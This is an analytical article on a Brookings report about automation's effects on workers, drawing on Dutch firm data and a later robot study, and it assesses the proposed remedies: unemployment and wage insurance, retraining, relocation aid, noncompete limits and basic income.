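The report concludes that automation is milder than a mass layoff, for two reasons. Studies of mass layoffs look at firms that dismiss about 30 percent or more of their workers at once, while an automation event adds only about 2 percent to departures in the first year and a trickle after that. People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs also earn lower wages for years, including in studies that used the same Dutch records, but Bessen and colleagues found no lasting fall in wages after automation.

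The difference in scale is clear, but the difference in wages is much less clear, because studies of mass layoffs usually follow the people who lost their jobs, while the Dutch averages cover everyone who was at the firm. If 9 in 100 workers had to take jobs that paid 10 percent less, the group's average daily wage would fall by only 0.9 percent.

The researchers did look at leavers separately, but compared them with people who had left firms in the control group. This comparison shows that people who leave automating firms do no worse than people who leave other firms, but not how leaving affects someone who would otherwise have stayed. So automation pushes out fewer people than a mass layoff, but the study gives little reason to think that it does less harm to each person it pushes out.

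### Which workers lose most

The effects differed most clearly by age. In the September 2019 version, workers aged 50 and over lost about 3 percent of their earnings a year, and those in their forties about 1.4 percent. Older workers were no more likely to leave the firm, but those who left spent longer without work. Five years after the event, 1.7 percent of the control group were in early retirement, and the share among incumbent workers was 0.3 percentage points higher.

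The report also says that automation does not mainly affect low-wage workers, contrary to a common view. The researchers had no data on occupations and had education data for only a small, unrepresentative group, so they ranked workers by pay among people of the same age. In September 2019 the losses were 2.2 percent a year for the best-paid quarter and 2.3 percent for the worst-paid.

By July 2020 the same comparison showed a loss of 1.3 percent for the best-paid quarter and 2.8 percent for the worst-paid, and the paper's summary listed lower-paid workers among those with larger losses. But its appendix reports that the difference is not statistically significant. Among colleagues at the same firm, the best-paid quarter lost more than the worst-paid, 1.5 percent against 0.7 percent, but this difference could also be due to chance. Both patterns can be true if lower-paid people more often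 work at firms where everyone loses more. The published article singles out workers with a middle level of education.

The report is therefore right that the harm is not confined to low-wage workers, but the study is too imprecise to show that low-wage workers lose no more than others. The study also excludes people who earned less than 5,000 euros a year. Workers hired within the previous three years, who more often had temporary contracts, showed no loss. They may have had fewer skills tied to the firm's old way of working, or the firm may have hired them with the new technology in mind.

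Losses were larger at small firms. The July 2020 estimates were 3.8 percent a year at firms with fewer than 20 employees and 1.2 percent at those with 500 or more. The survey includes too few small firms, so the true average loss is probably somewhat higher than the headline estimate. Losses also appeared in every major sector except hotels and restaurants, so factory robots can't explain all of them.

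### What counts as automation

The survey records only spending, so it doesn't show which technology a firm bought or whose tasks the technology took over. Custom software counts whether or not it replaces anyone. If a firm outsourced its computer department's work, its "automation costs" could jump and its staff could leave without a machine taking over any task. The threshold for an event is three times a firm's own usual share, so a firm that automates heavily every year may never have one, and a firm that normally spends almost nothing can have one after a modest purchase.

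In July 2020 Bessen and colleagues checked their measure against imports of robots and other automatic machinery. Firms that imported such machines were only about 3 percentage points more likely to have had an automation event, compared with a rate of 31 percent among all firms in the check. The researchers took this as support for their measure, which is meant to capture much more than imported machinery. But the link is weak, and it does not show how much of the spending went on automation in the report's narrow sense. The data also exclude finance, so they do not cover the loan officers and bank tellers that the report uses as examples.

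The comparison with computer spending is the strongest evidence that the measure captures something specific to automation. The researchers took a separate survey of firms' spending on computer hardware and applied the same threefold rule and the same kind of control group. About half of the firms had a computer event. Firms in the September 2019 comparison spent about 1,600 euros per worker on computers in the event year, not much less than firms spent in an automation event. Yet the study detected no loss of income among their workers, who were also no more likely to leave. When the researchers dropped automation events that coincided with computer events, the losses from automation became slightly larger.

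It's therefore hard to argue that workers lose out whenever their employer makes a big investment. It's less certain that computers are inherently harmless. According to the September 2019 paper, many firms were probably replacing old computers with new ones, and the old ones may have displaced workers years earlier.

### Dutch factories that bought robots

*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), a later Dutch study, shows some of what the survey could not. It used customs and trade records to identify industrial firms that imported robots between 2009 and 2020. Only 218 of nearly 47,000 firms did, but these were large and employed 6.8 percent of the workers. The study used labour force surveys, which recorded many of the workers' occupations, to separate people whose tasks a robot can do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, from everyone else.

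After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4 percent for the directly affected workers and rose by 3.4 percent for the others. Part of this is because robot adopters already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do. The researchers therefore controlled for fixed differences between workers, in effect comparing each person's pay with their own pay at other times. This reduced the fall to 1 percent and the rise to 1.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about half, which is right for the gain, but the loss shrank by four-fifths.

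The directly affected workers were also less likely to stay employed, and they worked fewer hours. This agrees with the earlier finding that people lose income mainly through lost work. The results also suggest that Bessen and colleagues may have seen no change in average daily wages because small losses for some workers offset small gains for others. However, robots are only one kind of automation, and the year-by-year estimates stop one year after adoption, before most of the losses in the earlier study occurred.

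*Robots and Workers* also casts some doubt on the earlier study's control group. When a firm's competitors adopted robots, the firm's employment fell and its directly affected workers lost out. Bessen and colleagues drew their control group from the same broad sectors as the automating firms, so some of those workers were probably at competitors. If automation at other firms was already lowering the control group's earnings, the comparison understates how much workers at the automating firms lost.

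## The policy recommendations, their reception and the evidence on them

*Automation: A Guide for Policymakers* gives its policy advice in a few paragraphs at the end. Bessen and colleagues ask governments to consider programmes that help workers learn new skills and move to new jobs, occupations, industries and places, which "might include" retraining, relocation assistance and temporary income support. They write that policies that make it harder to change jobs "could be viewed as problematic", and give the example of noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining or starting a rival firm for a time. They also advise against basing policy on mass unemployment that has not yet occurred.

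The report words its recommendations tentatively and gives no programme design, cost or trial evidence for them. It mentions temporary income support but makes no specific proposal on unemployment insurance. Brookings' summary of the conference nevertheless credited it with recommending better unemployment insurance. Bessen went further in Brookings' *How Will Automation Impact Middle-Class Jobs* (2020), a podcast released three days after the report, where he called for "better unemployment benefits" and work-study programmes. Brookings' *Machines and the middle class*, which lists lessons from the podcast, adds portable credentials, an idea that came from the interviewer, Marcus Casey.

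### Why Dutch benefits replaced so little

The advice on income support comes from one finding in the Dutch study. Over the five years after an automation event, unemployment, disability and welfare benefits replaced only about 13 percent of incumbent workers' lost earnings, or roughly 500 of the 3,800 euros. In the July 2020 version, Bessen and colleagues put the benefits at about 600 of 4,000 euros, or 15 percent. Bessen said in Gizmodo's *There’s an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It’s Just Mostly Invisible* that even the Dutch safety net was "not working".

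Yet Dutch unemployment insurance pays 75 percent of previous wages for two months and 70 percent after that. Bessen and colleagues attribute the low offset partly to these rates and the ceiling on insured wages. A 70 percent rate explains why the offset is below 100 percent, but not why it is only 13 percent. The ceiling can't explain much either. It was 71,628 euros a year in January 2024 (Leiden University, 2024). It was lower in the years of the study, but the average incumbent worker earned only about 35,000 euros.

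The two figures measure different things. The 70 percent applies to someone who is entitled to benefits, on the days when that person claims them. The 13 percent is a share of everything a whole group lost, including people who never claimed. If insurance had paid 70 percent of wages for all 18 extra days of non-employment, about 5 percent of a year, it would have paid

0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 percent of a year's earnings

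This is only about a third of the 11 percent loss, or 44 percent of it if the year has 260 working days. The benefits workers actually received came to 1.4 percent of a year's earnings (0.13 × 0.11), enough to cover about 40 percent of the extra days.

Quits probably explain some of the unpaid days. The study can't tell quits from layoffs, but workers who resign will probably not qualify for benefits, according to *If you resign from your job*, guidance from UWV, the Dutch agency that pays them. A few workers retired early or became self-employed. The study counts both groups as non-employed, but its benefit total leaves out early pensions and its earnings data leave out self-employment income, so the true loss was a little smaller than the measured one. Disability benefits fell slightly because some people with a partial disability stopped receiving them after finding a new job.

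Time limits seem less important. Until 2015 eligible workers could draw benefits for up to 38 months, and since 2016 the maximum has been 24. However, UWV ties the length of the benefit to years worked, so people with short careers get benefits for much less time than the maximum.

So the 13 percent offset is poor evidence that Dutch benefits are low for the people who receive them. Raising the benefit rate from 70 to 80 percent would increase the offset only to about 15 percent if nobody changed their behaviour. Covering people who don't qualify today could raise it more, but paying people who resign would also encourage resignations.

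### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

American benefits are lower to begin with. State unemployment insurance normally replaces 30 to 55 percent of a worker's prior income, according to The Hamilton Project's *Incomes Have Crashed. How Much Has Unemployment Insurance Helped*. In April 2020, when the federal government was adding $600 a week, the increase in benefits offset just over half of the private wages lost in the pandemic. Brookings' *Recession Remedies* (2022) found that the expansion helped lower-income workers most. Governments can evidently replace far more than 13 percent of lost income, though this is easier when millions lose their jobs at once and it is clear that they were laid off.

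Higher benefits can also keep people out of work longer. The average US estimate is that a 10 percent rise in benefits raises unemployment by about 5 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *Moving from Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation to a job losers’ stimulus program*, which argues that the effect is smaller in recessions. Hornstein, Karabarbounis and colleagues (2023) compared neighbouring small restaurants and shops during the pandemic and found that employment recovered more slowly at low-wage businesses than at high-wage ones, particularly where benefits were much more generous relative to low wages.

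A longer job search isn't always a waste, since some people use the time to retrain. Byron Auguste, who runs the non-profit Opportunity@Work, argued in Brookings' *The Future of Automation and the Middle Class* (2020) that paying the rent and feeding a family while retraining in mid-career is a bigger obstacle than tuition.

Wage insurance instead goes to people whose new job pays less than their old one. The United States offered it to some workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people displaced by imports. It covered up to half of the gap in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who were eligible went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the researchers estimate that the insurance paid for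 itself.

This looks promising given the Dutch results, in which older workers lost the most, mainly through time without a job. However, the evidence comes from workers displaced by trade, and nobody has run the same test on workers displaced by automation.

Such a test would be difficult in practice because those workers are hard to identify. Auguste complained that Trade Adjustment Assistance was slow and bureaucratic because people had to prove why they had lost their jobs. Proof would be even harder with automation. Bessen told Gizmodo that the extra departures can look like ordinary turnover from outside, and the Dutch researchers could measure only an average effect and could not tell which people left because of automation.

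It therefore makes more sense to help displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss. Bessen and colleagues lean toward this view when they describe automation as adding to an existing challenge for society. *An unemployment insurance system that works* (Darling and Raderman, 2023) lists automation and AI alongside pandemics, wars and trade disputes as reasons to repair the ordinary unemployment insurance system.

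### Retraining

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, said at the same event as Auguste that better training would do more for workers than "tweaks to the unemployment insurance system". The trials only partly support this claim.

Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, reported on a national trial in 28 parts of the United States. Jobseekers were randomly assigned to receive basic information about jobs, that information plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. Staff help raised earnings, but access to training money brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Many people without access to the money found training elsewhere, so the trial is a better test of the funding than of training itself.

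Training for a particular industry has done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, train them for jobs in fields such as information technology and health care, and help them with job searches and personal obstacles. The programmes raised earnings by a little over a tenth to more than a third. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid jobs, not just from getting more of them into work.

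These results are impressive, but the trainees were low-wage workers who had passed a screening. A 55-year-old who has just lost a job after twenty years at the same firm is in a different position. The trials don't show what would happen if a government offered the same courses to all displaced workers.

Workers exposed to AI also seem to gain from retraining. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman, Lahey and colleagues used records of 1.6 million spells of training in US public programmes from 2012 to 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who had received only help with job search. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about 25 percent less than those from less exposed occupations. Those who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the gain may reflect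 differences between people who sign up for training and those who do not. The data also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

New skills may also go out of date. Bessen gave the example of graphic designers, who had recently needed to know Flash, a web animation program that was obsolete by 2020. He favours combining classes with work experience, and said in ITIF's *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor, With James Bessen* (2020) that the country had invested too little in vocational education and in community colleges that work with local employers. The sectoral trials lend some support to this approach, since those programmes trained people for jobs that employers wanted to fill.

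### Relocation

The Dutch results offer little support for relocation assistance. Workers at automating firms were more likely to change industries, but Bessen said in the podcast that barriers to moving home were "not something we looked at in the Netherlands". He was thinking of the United States, where people had become less likely to move or change occupation. In a conference paper, Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found that automation generally had a larger impact on low-wage work in rural areas than in big cities, which is one reason to consider where workers live.

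Some of the best evidence that moving subsidies help comes from Germany, where the state has paid moving costs for unemployed people who take a distant job. Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2017), in *The Return to Labor Market Mobility*, used differences in how much local employment agencies promoted the subsidies. They found that people who moved with a subsidy got higher wages and more stable jobs. The result applies to people whom a subsidy can persuade to move. Paying moving costs doesn't make housing affordable in the new city, and Bessen named housing as one of the obstacles in his ITIF interview.

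### Noncompete agreements

About 18 percent of US workers have a noncompete agreement and 38 percent have had one at some point, according to The Century Foundation's *Why Noncompete Agreements Don’t Work*. The share is about 64 percent among executives of listed companies, and even in low-wage jobs, where few workers know trade secrets, it is about 13 percent.

Bessen had objected to noncompete agreements before the Dutch study. In an October 2014 *Atlantic* article, reposted in *Non-Compete, Non-Compute* (Low 2014), he described a scientist who took a job in another industry because of a noncompete, saw his specialised skills atrophy, and returned to his old employer after a year and a half. The article also cites Mark Garmaise's finding that managers earn less and firms invest less per employee in states that enforce the agreements.

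Later research supports him on innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used changes in state law and found that firms spend more on research but produce fewer patents when noncompetes are enforced more strictly. Inventors also change jobs less and start fewer businesses. According to ProMarket, firms cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, which suggests that ideas spread more slowly. Conversable Economist's *Noncompete Agreements Across High Income Countries* (2025) points out that California has banned noncompetes since 1872 without obvious harm to its technology industry. The effect of the ban is hard to isolate, though, because firms have other protections, such as nondisclosure agreements.

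None of this research is about people displaced by automation, and the Dutch study had no data on noncompetes. Noncompetes could plausibly hurt these workers by keeping them out of the industry they know best. But if rival firms are automating the same tasks, being free to join them may not help much. The case for limiting noncompetes is good, and it hardly depends on automation.

US law on noncompetes still varies by state. Minnesota made new ones unenforceable in 2023. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against nearly all noncompetes, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, but it still opposes many noncompetes, especially in health care, according to an op-ed on ArcaMax.

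The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Bessen suggested "expanding trade secrecy laws, and promoting occupational licensing" at the December 2019 conference. This is probably a reporting error, because he attacked the expansion of trade-secret law in a 2014 article and in August 2020 listed occupational licensing with noncompetes as a restriction on changing jobs. OECD researchers also describe licensing, which covers about a fifth of US workers, as such a restriction. MeriTalk also wrote that departing workers most often switch industries, but the study found only that they became more likely to do so.

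### Basic income and the conference's model of the economy

Andrew Yang's basic income was the rival proposal in 2020. Bessen and colleagues mention it only as a policy against mass unemployment. In the podcast, Bessen said a basic income might have some benefits, "but there's no need to do that because of automation".

Nir Jaimovich, Itay Saporta-Eksten, Henry Siu and Yaniv Yedid-Levi compared the options in a paper for the same conference. They used US survey data from the 1980s to identify the kinds of people who did routine work, then looked at similar people in 2017. The later group was more likely to do manual jobs or to be outside the labour force. The researchers built a model of the economy around this pattern and added one policy at a time, paid for with higher taxes. The table below shows Brookings' summary of the results.

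| Policy | Effect on workers | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for lower-skilled workers | More people in the labour force | Rises |
| Higher unemployment insurance | More income for the lower-skilled; less employment among the higher-skilled | No real change |
| Universal basic income | More income for the lower-skilled; fewer people in the labour force | Falls |
| Lower taxes on lower-skilled work | More lower-skilled and less higher-skilled labour | Roughly no change |

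The model's results support the report's approach, but they assume that retraining works, and the trials suggest that many programmes would not work as the model assumes. Basic income does badly in the model because the taxes needed to pay for it discourage work. Someone who cares more about poverty than about output could accept the lower output, since the model also predicts that basic income would reduce inequality.

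The 13 percent finding supports an argument for basic income that Bessen and colleagues don't discuss. A payment to everyone would reach people who get no unemployment insurance because they resign, retire early or never claim it. But it would be an expensive way to reach them, because by the report's estimate only about 1 percent of incumbent workers a year leave because of automation.

Zachary Parolin's conference paper suggests another option, helping people keep the jobs they have. Ten years after starting routine work, 72 percent of union members were still in a routine job and 9 percent were unemployed, compared with 46 and 20 percent of other workers. The conference handout gives lower figures for those who stayed, 60 percent of union members and 36 percent of other workers, but nearly the same gap. Union members were also less likely to move up into non-routine office and professional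 work, so the stability may have kept some of them from getting a better job. Unionized workplaces may also have been more stable for other reasons.

### Reception

The report received modest attention, most of it from Brookings. The institution published its conference summary and the podcast in the same month, and in June 2020 held a webinar, *Automation, training, and the middle class*, on how community colleges and employers could retrain workers. The December 2020 event where Auguste and Strain spoke was the fourth in the series. Bessen was not on either panel. MeriTalk covered his conference talk before the report came out.

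The Dutch study attracted more attention. Gizmodo's 2019 article is about the study alone. It also raised a political difficulty with Bessen's advice, since losses that reach workers a few at a time are less likely to prompt a public response than the closure of a whole warehouse. Bessen told Gizmodo that Yang was right about the political importance of workers who have done badly, even if he was wrong about mass unemployment. Boston University's *Automation, Labor Market Institutions, and the Middle Class* lists further press mentions of Bessen in outlets including *Nikkei*, *Fast Company* and *Vox*, but these concern the Dutch workers, his work on demand, or automation in general.

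Canada's Future Skills Centre, which funds and studies training, cites an early version of the Dutch study by Bessen and colleagues. Academic economists can cite their 2025 article, which has the evidence on workers in its final form and makes the Brookings summary largely unnecessary for research.
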